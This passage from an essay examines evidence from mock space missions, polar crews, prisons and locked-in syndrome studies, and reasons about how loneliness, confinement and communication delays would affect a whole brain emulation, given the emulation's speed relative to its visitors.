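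But mission control may simply have been annoying. It decided how the men spent their days, and it answered late. Reports of conflict with mission control also rose and fell with how much the two sides had to deal with each other. There were 23 in the eight months before the landing period and 12 in the eight months after it, which leaves six for the landing month. That is about twice the earlier rate, and the crew also sent more messages and made more critical remarks that month. This looks like ordinary friction. To establish displacement, researchers would need to show that complaints about mission control rose when the men were secretly angry with one another, and eight reports of conflict inside the crew are too few for that.

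If a crew of uploads is displacing its anger onto its operator, the operator might tolerate this to keep the peace among the uploads. But if the operator is causing the anger, it needs to change how it treats them.

### Why crews stop calling

A later series of Moscow missions, SIRIUS, used the same modules for simulated flights to the Moon. In 2019, three women and three men spent 120 days inside for SIRIUS-19. They could telephone mission control in the first and last ten days. In between, every message took five minutes to arrive.

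Supolkina, Yusupova and colleagues (2021), in *External Communication of Autonomous Crews Under Simulation of Interplanetary Missions*, counted 320 calls in the first ten days, lasting 11 hours in total, and 34 in the last ten, lasting 1 hour and 17 minutes. The average call was about two minutes long in both periods, so the drop in talking time came from fewer calls. Video messages fell from 200 in the first week to fewer than 120 a week at the end, and the crew mentioned fewer problems and asked for less. Communication had declined similarly in Mars-500, and in both missions it picked up only around the landing.

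Supolkina and colleagues call this "detachment" and mostly regard it as a sign of competence, since people who know how to run the habitat don't need to ask. But they also describe a less healthy pattern in Mars-500, especially during and after a simulated loss of all communication. The crew told mission control less about its problems, so mission control's advice became less useful, and each side began to act on guesses about the other. Both grew dissatisfied. This is much like the loneliness loop, but between two groups instead of two people.

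*The main phenomena of space crews’ communication* describes messages to mission control as carrying feelings as well as information, so a crew that starts sending fewer of them might be coping better or confiding less.

### Did the crews grow closer?

If a crew turns away from mission control, its members might turn to one another. Supolkina and colleagues report that the SIRIUS-19 crew became more united, but this is true only of work. Between day 18 and day 116, their index of how far crew members chose one another as workmates rose from 0.56 to 0.67, while the index for leisure fell from 0.78 to 0.56. These values are all multiples of one ninth, so the rise was one step on the scale and the fall was two.

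Two days a week, the men in Mars-500 wore small radio sensors that recorded who was near whom. *Wireless Monitoring of Changes in Crew Relations during Long-Duration Mission Simulation* (Johannes, Sitev and colleagues, 2015) found that the crew spent somewhat less time together as the mission went on, though the trend explained only 14% of the day-to-day variation. The men met mostly in pairs, and gatherings of three or four were more common in the first half of the mission. Crew members a and d were one of the stronger pairs, even though nobody had named a as someone he talked to often, so being near someone evidently didn't always mean talking to him.

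Both crews worked together well enough, but they did not grow steadily closer. They spent more of their free time apart, as the winterers in Antarctica did.

### The New Year's party

An earlier Moscow mission, SFINCSS-99, went much worse. Four Russians spent 240 days in a simulated space station, and two international groups of four joined them, one after the other, for 110 days each. The second international group included the only woman, the Canadian health researcher Judith Lapierre.

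The crew celebrated New Year 2000 with vodka. During the party, a Russian crewmate pulled Lapierre out of view of the cameras and kissed her by force, according to McGill Reporter's *Tales from the fishbowl*. Russian participants described the kiss as a gallant gesture, The Washington Times (2000) reported, and the organisers denied that the incident was important. *Living on the edge* adds that crew members also came to blows during the mission. The Japanese member of the group left on day 63, and Basner and colleagues think the conflict at the party was probably why.

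Lapierre could have left too, but she stayed because 80 experiments were under way and she had done nothing wrong. She also spoke kindly of many of her crewmates. Each crew member could phone home for ten minutes a week, and two of the Russians often gave her their turns so she could talk to her husband for half an hour.

The groups in SFINCSS-99 had not met or trained together beforehand, whereas the Mars-500 crew had. That may be why Mars-500 was calmer, but the missions also differed in group size and the mix of men and women. SFINCSS-99 shows that a screened crew can become dangerous for one of its members and that the people in charge may play down the danger. Lapierre could have left, and she could speak to the press afterwards. An upload in her position would need its operator to separate it from the crewmate, and the operator might have the same reasons as the organisers in Moscow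 for calling the matter unimportant.

### Trouble after the midpoint

Mock missions can test the third-quarter effect without the polar darkness. Mars-500 showed no such effect in any measure of mood or behaviour. Energy was lowest and tiredness highest in the second quarter, before the landing. But with only six men, the researchers could easily have missed a modest dip.

HI-SEAS, a series of missions on the Hawaiian volcano Mauna Loa, somewhat supports the idea that the second half is harder. Each crew of six lived in a dome with 1,300 square feet of floor (about 120 square metres), thin walls and bedrooms smaller than a walk-in closet. They allowed themselves six to eight minutes of shower time a week, and messages took 20 minutes each way. *Biobehavioral and psychosocial stress changes during three 8–12 month spaceflight analog missions* (Rosenberg, Jannasch and colleagues, 2022) followed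 18 people in three crews, using questionnaires, wristbands and samples of hair and urine.

Rosenberg and colleagues describe four phases. Stress hormones were high at first, while the crew was adapting. Dopamine and serotonin then fell, which they attribute to deprivation. Later, mood and social life became unsettled, and finally people's sleeping hours and outlooks diverged, much like those of a and b in Moscow. Problems were most likely after about six months, and they came and went until the end rather than easing in the last quarter.

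The timing is hard to interpret because two of the missions lasted eight months and one lasted twelve. Six months was three-quarters of the way through the shorter missions but only halfway through the longer one. If people struggle after six months regardless of the mission's length, the cause is the time they have spent inside rather than the stage they have reached. Some of the measurements are also weak, since the urine samples came from only 12 people and most of the dopamine and serotonin in urine is made outside the brain.

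In another Moscow study, *Crew Tension during a Space Station Simulation*, Sandal (2001) followed three people for 135 days and found a different pattern, with tension rising at the beginning, around the middle and towards the end. The first rise came from competition over who would lead. These missions suggest that most long stays have bad patches, but not that anyone can predict when they will come.

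### A year in Houston

NASA has run two 378-day mock missions, called CHAPEA, at the Johnson Space Center, each with a crew of four. The first ended on 6 July 2024 and the second on 31 October 2026.

The crew lived in a windowless 3D-printed habitat of 1,700 square feet (158 square metres), and stayed inside the building even on "Marswalks" (NASA, 2025). Email was their only contact with family and friends. NASA's *CHAPEA Mission 2 Crew Reflects After 378 Days on Simulated Mars* (2026) gives the delay as up to 22 minutes each way. (An earlier NASA announcement (2026) says up to 45 minutes each way, which is probably the round-trip time.) For two weeks the crew heard from nobody outside, as if the sun had come between Mars and the Earth, according to Texas Public Radio's *They spent more than a year inside a NASA hangar in Houston* (2026).

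The crew's accounts are cheerful. The flight engineer, James Spicer, received more than 4,000 emails, about 11 a day, and was surprised by how little he missed constant news and social media. Ellen Ellis, the medical officer, said that on most days she didn't feel isolated, because she had three teammates to rely on. Interaksyon's *Crew from NASA's simulated Mars mission emerges after 378 days in isolation* (2026) reports that she also described the year as "captivity of our own free will".

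People speaking at a ceremony in front of their families and NASA's managers are unlikely to complain, so we can learn little from these accounts about the bad weeks. When the crew came out, the scientists were just starting two weeks of interviews and tests and had not yet published results. The sample will probably stay small. NASA (2024) planned a third, nearly identical mission so that researchers could combine the data, but it now plans to replace CHAPEA with a broader programme for the Moon and Mars, which could start its own year-long mission in August 2027.

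### What six people can show

Space agencies or researchers carefully chose healthy volunteers for all these missions. The Mars-500 men were paid and knew that journalists were following them. Some volunteers, including Lapierre, hoped to become astronauts. Ordinary people would probably do worse. The crews also knew when they would get out, and the burst of activity in the last 20 days of Mars-500 suggests that this mattered to them.

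Mock crews in Moscow and Houston didn't have to worry that a broken pump would kill them. Crew members could also leave early. *Retinal vascular changes and arterial stiffness during 8-month isolation and confinement* reports that one of the six crew members in SIRIUS-21, an eight-month mission, went home after 33 days because of complications from a minor arm injury. Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that evacuating someone would take 30 minutes from HI-SEAS and nine months from Mars.

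Then there are the numbers. Two of the six Mars-500 men came through untroubled. If we treat the six as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of people who would do as well runs from about 4% to 78%, which is hardly worth knowing. The absence of any breakdown doesn't prove much either. If each man had had a 30% chance of one, independently of the others, all six would still have escaped

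0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12,

or about 12% of the time. The 444 weekly questionnaires don't help with this, because they describe the same six men over and over.

Combining crews gives larger samples, but the stays are usually shorter. *Social support from different sources and its relationship with stress* covers 64 people, but 52 of them were inside for only 45 days, which may be too short for confinement to have much effect. In the 105-day pilot for Mars-500, stress ratings, stress hormones and sleep did not change, according to *Multi-System Adaptation to Confinement During the 180-Day Controlled Ecological Life Support System*.

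We also can't tell from Mars-500 whether confinement made crew member e unhappy. The researchers had little access to the men before or after the mission, and he may have been unhappy at home too.

Still, six people are enough to show that an outcome is possible. A person can live in a sealed habitat for 17 months and apparently stay well. Another can report symptoms of depression nearly every week while three of his crewmates report none, and averaging the crew's reports will hide his symptoms.

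## Which of these findings would hold for an upload?

Prisoners, winter crews and volunteers on mock missions have each lived under some of the conditions an early upload would face, but nobody has lived under all of them at once. The entries in the last column of this table are guesses for one upload running alone.

| | Prison isolation | Polar winter | Mock mission | Early upload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
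| Company | Guards, with a few calls or visits | About 12 to 200 colleagues | Usually a crew of three to six | Staff and perhaps family, but no other upload |
| Consent | None | Yes | Yes | Yes, but before the scan |
| Ability to leave | None | None until spring, except in some emergencies | At any time | None |
| Known end date | Sometimes | Roughly | Yes | Perhaps not |
| Control over surroundings | Almost none | Some | Some | Whatever the operator allows |
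| Sensory variety | Very low | Low | Low | Anything from a blank room to a detailed world |
| Danger | Violence and self-harm | Cold, fire and illness | Little | Deletion, alteration, theft or lack of money |
| Observation by others | Guards, at any time | Crewmates, most of the day | Cameras and mission control | Possibly total, including its brain activity |
| Bodily strain | Inactivity and poor sleep | Cold, darkness and sometimes thin air | Inactivity and dim light | Only what the emulation reproduces |

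The prisoner is the closest match to an upload in access to company and ability to leave. The crews are closer in that they consented, though an upload's consent would be unusual because the volunteer would have agreed to a life that nobody had tried, and the upload might have no way to withdraw.

### The argument for transfer

The case for applying human evidence to uploads has five steps:

1. An emulation reproduces the workings of a particular brain closely enough to behave as that person would.
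2. The person's need for company comes from the workings of that brain.
3. So the upload needs company too.
4. People who need company and don't get it usually become distressed.
5. So an upload without company would usually become distressed, if it can feel anything.

Step 1 is true by definition, because software that didn't behave as the person would wouldn't be a whole brain emulation. But the first software an operator switches on might not meet that definition.

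The findings on loneliness might not hold for an upload that copies only the brain's wiring. In *Everything and More*, the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum doubts that feelings and motivation would carry over, because a connectome, the map of that wiring, leaves out hormones and neuromodulators. Neuromodulators are chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine that change how neurons respond to one another. They can switch a whole circuit on or off, and in the roundworm they act on every neuron and synapse. Drugs that calm or excite people also work on this chemistry, probably without changing the wiring. Cacioppo and Hawkley describe loneliness as a kind of motivation, so Mandelbaum's doubt would extend to it.

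An upload with no motivation at all would be easy to spot because it wouldn't do anything on its own, but a partial error would be harder to see. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, define fidelity as how well a model's behaviour matches the original person's, and they expect operators to trade it against cost. They note that if the software misses synapses when it reconstructs a scan, the upload could have lost or distorted memories. If an operator simulated the chemistry of mood in less detail to save money, the upload might reason and remember well but need less company than the person did. It might equally need more, or get no comfort from company. Poor fidelity makes an upload's loneliness harder to predict, but it isn't a reason to expect less of it.

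Steps 2 and 4 are claims about people. Step 4 has good evidence, since nearly all of Tomova's volunteers felt lonelier after ten hours alone. Step 2 has less direct support, but it is hard to see how people could need company if the brain had no part in it.

The argument predicts that an upload will react to isolation and confinement much as the same person would have. The Mars-500 men differed widely in their reactions, and those differences persisted, so an operator might learn more from how its volunteer coped with solitude before the scan than from average results for prisoners or crews.

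### Causes in the body

Darkness, cold, thin air and inactivity probably caused some of the trouble that winter and mock-mission crews had. An upload might face none of these conditions, so perhaps isolation would affect it much less.

This objection is correct for some of the findings. Linssen and Lemmens (2016), in *Embodiment in Whole-Brain Emulation and its Implications for Death Anxiety*, note that an emulation needs no oxygen or nutrients. Linssen and Koene give the brain's limited oxygen supply as an example of something a modeller might prefer to leave out. The effects of altitude would then disappear. So would the effects of cold on the thyroid gland, unless the programmers simulated both the gland and the cold.

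Other effects that look bodily depend partly on the brain. The clock that let one Mars-500 man drift to a 25-hour day is in the brain, so a faithful emulation would include it. An upload in dim, unchanging light would probably drift as well, though a virtual sunrise should be an easy way to prevent this. If the emulation reproduced the brain's need for sleep, poor sleep would presumably affect an upload's mood and attention as it does anyone's. An upload's brain could not physically shrink like those in the Antarctic scans, but its simulated synapses could still weaken if the emulation included the processes that weaken synapses in isolated rodents.

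An upload would also lose some of the comforts of having a body. Winter crews cook and eat together, and a prisoner with nothing else to do can do press-ups. A virtual run might do little to improve an upload's mood unless the emulation also reproduced the chemical changes that running causes in the brain.

An upload with no body to injure might feel the same despair as a prisoner but be unable to show it through self-harm. An operator who counted injuries, as researchers did in New York's jails, would then find none.

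This objection is weakest against the findings on loneliness. In the Vienna experiment only the calls differed between the two days, so darkness, altitude and inactivity can't explain the extra loneliness. The prison results are harder to attribute to isolation alone, because isolated prisoners get less exercise than other prisoners and may sleep worse.

Linssen and Lemmens argue that even an upload would need a body of some kind, whether a robot or an avatar (a simulated body in a virtual world), so an operator could not avoid bodily problems by running a mind without one. In their view, no part of the brain does only thinking and could work without the rest. Many brain areas, including frontal areas involved in planning, are laid out as maps, so that neighbouring points on the skin or in the field of view correspond to neighbouring points in the brain. The brain also uses its visual areas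 to imagine and predict things, and the cerebellum, best known for controlling movement, contributes to language and emotion.

This argument is stronger for sensory input than for motor output. People with locked-in syndrome can still think clearly despite losing nearly all movement, but they also continue to see and hear. An upload could probably do without working legs, but without sight, hearing or touch it would be worse off than the McGill students, who could still see diffuse light and feel the bed beneath them.

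People adapt quickly to an unfamiliar body if the connection is good. When someone steers a robot and sees through its camera, they soon feel as if they are where the robot is, and their skin reacts when the robot is in danger. According to Linssen and Lemmens, this sense of presence breaks down if the signals are delayed or if the person feels an object in a different place from where they see it. An upload with a slow, clumsy avatar would therefore have a bodily strain that no winter crew has faced, even if providing a body is a small engineering problem compared with copying a brain, as *Everything and More* suggests.

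### Rich virtual surroundings

Polar crews live in the same few rooms all winter, but an operator could give an upload forests, cities and weather. Rich scenery would relieve sensory restriction and whatever part of the crews' trouble came from monotony. It would not relieve loneliness, which Tomova's participants felt even in a comfortable room. An operator could add artificial people, but if they helped, they would do so as a kind of company rather than as scenery.

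The upload would also still be confined. Linssen and Lemmens discuss Second Life, an online world in which users can build objects and teleport. Its restrictions exist only because its developers chose to enforce them. An upload would run into the limits of its own world every day. Linssen and Lemmens think it might feel a kind of claustrophobia if the operator restricted its avatar to save money or gave it tools that were hard to use. This is speculation, but the polar evidence makes it plausible. Winter crews fell out with headquarters even though they could blame the weather for most of what they couldn't do, whereas an upload would know that people had chosen all of its restrictions.

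### Adaptation and locked-in syndrome

People get used to conditions that others think would be unbearable. Locked-in syndrome is probably the most striking example. It usually follows a brainstem stroke and leaves the person awake and able to think but unable to speak or move anything except the eyes. Many patients communicate by blinking or looking up and down. Like an upload, they depend on other people for almost everything and need an interface to be understood.

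*A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome* (Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues, 2011) asked 168 members of a French association for people with the condition to rate their life from −5, the worst period of their life, to +5, the best period before they became locked in. Of the 65 people who gave enough answers to include, 47 (72%) scored zero or above, which the researchers counted as happy. The happy group typically scored +3. The other 18 were very unhappy, with a median of −4.

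The survey reached fewer people than these percentages suggest. Ninety-one people replied, a response rate of 54%, and the researchers had to leave out 26 of them because answers were missing. If none of the 103 people outside the analysis were happy, the share of happy people among all 168 would be

47 ÷ 168 = 28%,

and if all of them were, it would be

(168 − 18) ÷ 168 = 89%.

Bruno and colleagues think most of the biases make the results look too good. People who skipped the well-being questions had more pain than those who answered them. Relatives or carers helped with the questionnaire, which may have discouraged complaints. Even among those counted as happy, only half wanted doctors to revive them if their heart stopped.

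People who had been locked in for longer tended to be happier, perhaps because they had adapted or because the unhappy ones had died sooner. Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues helped to separate these explanations in *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome* (2015) by following the same people over time. They sent questionnaires to 197 members of the same French association in 2007, so their sample probably overlaps with Bruno's. Sixty-seven replied, and 39 of those replied again in 2013. Of the 30 who rated their lives both times, 11 had improved, 10 had stayed the same and 9 had got worse. Only two people had died, so deaths can't have distorted the comparison much, but the researchers lost touch with many others. Participants had already been locked in for a median of seven years at the start, so any adaptation had probably happened before then.

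Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023), in *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome*, reviewed 13 studies and found that most patients reported reasonable well-being. The results for depression were mixed. Patients looked more depressed on the Beck Depression Inventory, the questionnaire the Mars-500 crew filled in, than on a scale designed for people who can hardly move. Physical disability can raise a person's Beck score even if they are not depressed. An upload's score might instead be too low if its emulation left out appetite or tiredness, because the upload could not report changes in either.

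The review overstates the evidence for recovery in one place. Yoshiki and colleagues write that anxiety and mood disorders in the French group fell from 55% to 31% over six years. In the original paper, 31% is the share of people who developed such a disorder during those years.

Newer studies avoid some of the problems with helpers. In *Quality of life and mental health in the locked-in-state*, Aust, Linse and colleagues (2022) gave questionnaires to people in Germany with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. The patients answered on an eye-tracking screen, without help from relatives. Three of the 15 in the main analysis had moderate symptoms of depression, and seven took antidepressants. How well people seem to have adapted depends a good deal on the question. When the patients chose and rated the areas of life that mattered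 most to them, their median score was 66 out of 100, but when they simply rated their quality of life from 0 to 10, the median was 4.

All 15 patients had a partner. Eleven of them named their relationship among the most important parts of their lives, and their median satisfaction with it was 100 out of 100. Aust and colleagues set out to compare patients with their relatives, so they left out eight other patients who finished the questionnaires but had no relative taking part. Those eight might have been the most useful patients for studying isolation.

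The people in the other studies had company too. In the French survey of 2008, 64% had a partner and 82% were comfortable with their personal relationships. Kuzma-Kozakiewicz, Andersen and colleagues interviewed 19 locked-in people with ALS in Poland for *An observational study on quality of life and preferences to sustain life* (2019). Yoshiki and colleagues report that partners cared for 16 of these patients and children for two, and that the patients rated their quality of life positively on the whole.

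The surveys therefore show that people can adapt to paralysis while they have company, but not that they can adapt to loneliness. One survey in the review *Health and wellbeing outcomes associated with loneliness for people with disability* included 671 people with an IQ below 80. They had presumably had decades to get used to their condition, but those who felt lonely were still more likely to have depression, anxiety disorders and suicidal thoughts. As in other studies of this kind, depression may have caused some of the loneliness.

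Bruno and colleagues found that people who lived with a partner were no more likely to be happy than those who didn't, which counts somewhat against the importance of company. But someone without a partner may still see carers and visitors every day, and a sample of 65 people is too small to rule out a modest difference.

Being able to communicate seems to matter. People who had recovered some speech were more likely to be happy. In the follow-up by Rousseau and colleagues, those who used a yes-no code had a median score of 2, compared with 3 for those who didn't (p = 0.02). The difference was no longer significant when the researchers adjusted for suicidal thoughts, but that adjustment may hide part of the harm, since being unable to say what you mean may itself make you suicidal.

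There is very little evidence about people who cannot even move their eyes. Undark's *Locked-in Syndrome and the Misplaced Presumption of Misery* (2022) describes one such man, who answered yes-no questions through brain implants. He indicated that he was rarely sad and that his life had meaning. The researcher Niels Birbaumer, who shared a video of this with the magazine, said that too few such patients had received implants to draw firm conclusions. In the three years after the operation, the man's communication became slower and less clear, and his doctor suspected a technical fault. An upload whose interface deteriorated in the same way would become more isolated even if its operator's policy did not change.

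Patients may be in pain even if they don't report it. In the *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome*, 25 of 51 people said they were in pain, and most of those 25 said they did not tell clinical staff.

Adaptation also takes time. Bruno and colleagues suggest that well-being may take up to a year to settle after the stroke, and that people who ask to die soon afterwards should wait before deciding. A new upload might go through a similar period, when its mood would be a poor guide to how it would feel later. But that is no reason for an operator to keep it isolated in the meantime. Danish prisoners in ordinary units became less depressed over their first months, while those in solitary did not.

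### Conditions that no human group has shared

An upload may have no date of return. Some prisoners have no release date either, and most people with locked-in syndrome do not expect to recover fully, but a prisoner can hope for a pardon and a paralysed person can go home to their family. An upload's body is gone, so it could not go back to its old life even if everything went well. It might also never get the lift that the Mars-500 crew seemed to get as the end of their mission approached.

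The first upload would also be the only one of its kind. When the *Belgica*'s crew fell ill, each man could see that the others had the same symptoms. A prisoner in solitary can learn what happened to earlier prisoners. If the first upload felt that its memories had gone flat, neither its friends nor its engineers could tell it whether that was normal. It could compare experiences with a copy of itself, but the copy would know no more than it did.

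Finally, other people could alter an upload's mind as well as its surroundings. Guards can take away a prisoner's books, and the organisers of Mars-500 could stage an emergency, but none of them could edit a person's memories. Linssen and Lemmens quote a warning from the emulation researcher Anders Sandberg that an emulation's mental states can be "erased or changed by anybody with access to the system". An operator might, out of kindness, reduce an upload's loneliness directly. The upload and its family could then no longer take its contentment as a sign that it was well.

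Each of these conditions seems more likely to increase an upload's distress than reduce it, but the studies of prisoners and crews can't show by how much.

### How safely each finding transfers

The ranking below runs from the finding most likely to hold for an upload to the least likely. It combines two judgements: how well established the finding is in people, and how much of its cause an upload would share. The order of neighbouring rows is very uncertain.

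| Rank | Finding in people | Why it is in this position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Most people who lack company soon feel lonely | In the best experiments, little changed except the company |
| 2 | People react very differently to confinement | An upload should keep the person's temperament, though the evidence comes from small crews |
| 3 | The amount of contact is a poor guide to loneliness | Loneliness depends on how people see their company, which a good emulation should preserve |
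| 4 | Long loneliness makes depression more likely | It probably causes some depression in people, but a cheap emulation might get the chemistry of mood wrong |
| 5 | Some closed groups split, quarrel or turn against the people in charge | This fits a crew of different uploads, but nobody has studied a crew of copies |
| 6 | Very poor surroundings cause boredom, confusion and sometimes hallucinations | Suggestion explains part of the effect, and an operator could easily provide better surroundings |
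| 7 | Isolated prisoners have more symptoms and harm themselves more | Punishment, violence and selection contribute, and an upload may have no body to injure |
| 8 | Sleep and daily rhythms drift without daylight | This depends on how much of the body clock the emulation includes, and virtual daylight should prevent it |
| 9 | Cold, darkness and thin air worsen mood and sleep | Most of the causes need a body that an upload would lack |
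| 10 | Mood is worst just after the midpoint | The effect is doubtful in people, and an upload with no end date has no midpoint |

Even for the findings near the top, only the direction of the effect applies to an upload. An operator would be guessing if they used the prison studies' 0.45 or the Vienna experiment's 13 points to forecast how an upload would feel after a year.

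## Whom could an upload talk to, and at what speed?

How well an upload could talk to people outside would depend on how fast the emulation ran. The speed ratio, k, expresses this:

k = subjective time ÷ outside time.

An upload lives k days for each day its family lives, which is ten days at k = 10 and a tenth of a day at k = 0.1.

| | k = 0.1 | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A two-minute pause outside feels like | 12 seconds | 2 minutes | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
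| A conversation of one subjective hour takes, outside | 10 hours | 1 hour | 12 minutes | 6 minutes |
| A 42-day test lasts, in subjective days | 4.2 | 42 | 210 | 420 |
| A weekly call comes every | 17 subjective hours | 7 subjective days | 35 subjective days | 70 subjective days |
| One hour of a visitor's speech per outside day is worth, per subjective day | 10 hours | 1 hour | 12 minutes | 6 minutes |

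A fast upload would have to wait for replies, much as an astronaut on Mars would. *Psychological monitoring in isolated, confined, and extreme environments* (Richard, 2026) gives the delay between Earth and Mars as 4 to 24 minutes each way, so an answer takes at least 8 to 48 minutes. For an upload running at ten times human speed (k = 10), a friend who leaves for two minutes to answer the door is silent for 20 minutes.

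Tests would also last longer for the upload than for its operator. If an operator ran its first upload alone for a seemingly cautious 42 days at k = 10, the upload would experience 420 days alone. That is longer than NASA's crews spent in the Houston habitat, and each of those crew members had three companions.

An upload running at a tenth of human speed (k = 0.1) would have frequent contact by its own clock, since a weekly call would reach it about every 17 hours. But a conversation that lasted one hour for the upload would take ten hours of the visitor's time, and the upload's children would grow ten years older in one of its own years.

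### How fast could the first uploads run?

The forum essay that put the cost of an upload at 20,000 chips also estimates a top speed. The emulation advances in steps of 100 microseconds of brain time, and every chip has to finish a step and exchange signals with the others before the next step can begin. To run at speed k, the computer must complete each step within

100 ÷ k microseconds.

With 20,000 chips, each chip handles about 4.3 million neurons and needs about 11 microseconds to update them. At five times human speed (k = 5), each update must finish within 20 microseconds, which leaves about 9 microseconds for the synapses and the messages between chips. At ten times human speed (k = 10), the limit is 10 microseconds, which is too short to update even the neurons. The essay concludes that about five times human speed is the practical maximum.

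An operator with more money could probably go somewhat faster. Twice as many chips would cut the time spent on neurons to about 5.5 microseconds per step, so k = 10 might be possible at double the price. At k = 100, each step would have to finish in one microsecond, which is about how long a single message takes to make a round trip across the network, and extra chips wouldn't shorten that trip.

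These figures apply to the chips of 2026, and nobody has tested them on a real emulation. Attempts so far, such as the Fudan model, have been much slower. Zanichelli and colleagues report that simulating a mammal's brain in real time strains computing power, memory and the links between chips, even with simplified neurons. The first uploads therefore seem more likely to run at or below human speed than above it. The k = 10 column is more relevant to later or richer operators.

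If the hardware can reach k = 1, the operator can hold it there by pausing the computer between steps. The upload would not notice the pauses, because its sense of time would stop too. But at the essay's prices the chips cost 40,000 dollars an hour even while paused, so an hour of the upload's life would cost 40,000 dollars at k = 1 and 8,000 at k = 5. Unless the upload had a right to run at human speed, an operator would be tempted to run it as fast as possible.

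One compromise is to slow the upload down only for calls. Suppose it runs at k = 1 during a one-hour call each day and at k = 5 for the other 23 hours. In each outside day it lives through

(23 × 5) + 1 = 116 subjective hours,

so the daily call comes about every 4.8 subjective days. Slowing down for the call makes the conversation natural, but it does little about the long gaps between calls.

If the hardware can't reach k = 1, the operator has no such choice, and visitors will have to be patient.

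### A late voice and a slow voice

A difference in speed changes how a voice sounds, while a radio delay only makes it arrive late. Speech at 150 words a minute would reach an upload at k = 10 as one word every four seconds, at a pitch too low to hear. An upload at k = 0.1 would hear a minute of the same speech as a six-second squeak.

Software could correct this by recording what the visitor says and playing it to the upload at normal speed. The upload would still have to wait for the recording, so experiments with delayed messages are relevant to uploads.

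The comparison with a call to Mars is inexact because both people on that call wait equally long. Suppose a visitor and an upload at k = 10 each talk for five minutes by their own clocks, and the software records each turn in full before playing it. The call takes 11 outside minutes. The visitor talks for five of them, listens for five and waits for one, and so might think the call went smoothly. The upload experiences 110 minutes, spending ten talking or listening and 100 waiting.

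The signal delay between Earth and Mars is the same for a one-word reply as for a long story. For an upload running ten times faster than the person speaking to it, the wait would depend on the length of the message. A "yes" would take seconds of the upload's time, and a six-minute story would take an hour. The upload would do better to receive long stories as recordings, which could accumulate while it did something else.

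When an upload runs slower than real time (k < 1), the visitor does the waiting. This spares the upload some boredom, but visitors who spend most of a call waiting may call less often.

### Fifty seconds from the space station

*Communication Delays Impact Behavior and Performance Aboard the International Space Station* (Kintz and Palinkas, 2016) describes the most realistic experiment on delay. Three astronauts on the station and 18 people at mission control did ten tasks together, including repairs, cargo transfers and the weekly cleaning. In four of them, each message took 50 seconds to arrive, so an answer took at least 100 seconds. An upload at k = 5 would experience a 20-second wait for a reply as 100 seconds.

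The four delayed tasks covered every combination of critical or routine and new or familiar, so the delay was not limited to the hard ones. After each task the participants answered questions about their performance, stress and communication, and the astronauts also rated the crew's well-being.

*Assessment of the State of Communication Delay Research*, a NASA review by Karasinski, Landon and colleagues (2025), reports that astronauts' well-being and communication quality were significantly lower in tasks with delayed communication, and that people felt stressed and frustrated. NASA also reports that they worked less efficiently.

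These results come from very few people. The three astronauts filled in 22 questionnaires between them, and one of them said afterwards that they "didn't participate enough to really bring in useful data". The researchers had planned 16 tasks, half of them with delayed communication. The measure of "crew well-being" was also narrower than its name suggests. It added together ratings of whether crew members could cope with the task in their own way, got along, and could concentrate. It did not include loneliness, so a lonely astronaut could still have scored well.

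### When people give up on a reply

*Assessing the Impact of Communication Delay on Behavioral Health and Performance*, by Palinkas, Chou and colleagues, describes a test of longer delays in an undersea habitat. The crew dealt with three staged problems, with delays of zero, five and ten minutes each way. They felt that five minutes was as bad as having no contact. One comment was, "Whether it was 5 minutes or 20 minutes, we were on our own." In a mock lionfish-sting emergency, the delay put the patient's safety at risk. Mission control also based its advice on what the crew had last reported doing, although they had since moved on.

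If an upload runs ten times as fast as a human brain (k = 10), a friend who takes an hour to reply is answering something the upload said ten hours earlier by its own clock.

Other experiments suggest that the harm rises with the delay and then levels off. In a laboratory study that Karasinski and colleagues review, teams managed resources less well as delays grew. But in field tests of mock Mars exploration, people reported little difference between delays of five and ten minutes each way, presumably because even at five minutes they had stopped expecting help in time to use it.

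Several experiments have used HERA, a habitat at NASA's Johnson Space Center where crews usually stay for 45 days. In one, a chain of people had to pass messages to the right person. Four out of five messages arrived when there was no delay, but only one in five did with a three-minute delay. Dorothy Carter of Michigan State University thinks delay is harmful because it prevents people from concentrating on the same problem at the same time. *NASA-backed study reveals key to teamwork under pressure* (Tekip, 2026) reports that her team connected HERA crews to a mock mission control at the university, then used a computer model to simulate a larger sample. The model can show what would follow if Carter is right, but it is not a substitute for testing more people.

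Delays also affect the people on the ground. Diamond, Leon and de León (2025), in *Mars Mission Communication Delays and Impact on Mission Controller Performance*, imposed a delay of 20 minutes each way during a 21-day mock mission. The controllers finished all their tasks when they could talk in real time, but left about a sixth unfinished under the delay. They also made mistakes on six record forms under the delay, compared with one in real time. Their stress did not change significantly with the delay, but it rose when things went wrong, and the crew did not notice. An upload might also fail to notice that its engineer was stressed, and might take curt replies personally.

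Training helps people cope with message delays. Some crews in HERA and the undersea habitat learned rules for keeping track of which message answered which. They rated their dealings with mission control about as highly on days with delays as on days without them, while untrained crews rated the days with delays much lower. A person planning to be uploaded could learn similar rules with their family before the scan.

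### Does a delay make people lonely?

Karasinski and colleagues examined 52 experiments and found only 15 that were relevant to spaceflight and reported the effects of communication delay. None of this research measured how connected people felt to their families. Researchers have mostly tested whether a crew can still do practical tasks, such as fixing a pump, when communication is delayed.

The best evidence on loneliness comes from interviews with 13 people, five of them former HERA crew members. They said that communication delays made crews feel more isolated but also more independent, with less interference from mission control. Some crews grew closer, and some people felt severely lonely, depending partly on how the crew got on. When delays were as long as on a Mars mission, people could contact home only by email, and they missed hearing voices and treasured recordings.

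Evidence from Moscow also suggests that a delay need not harm relations within a crew. In one mock mission, crew members' sense of unity with mission control seemed to fade over time, whether or not there was a delay. In the 105-day pilot for Mars-500, crew members rated their mood higher when they could plan their own work, but the delay began at the same time as this freedom, so nobody can separate their effects.

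All these crews had one another, but an upload running alone would have nobody to grow closer to. A communication delay would probably hurt it more, though nobody has tested this, even in people.

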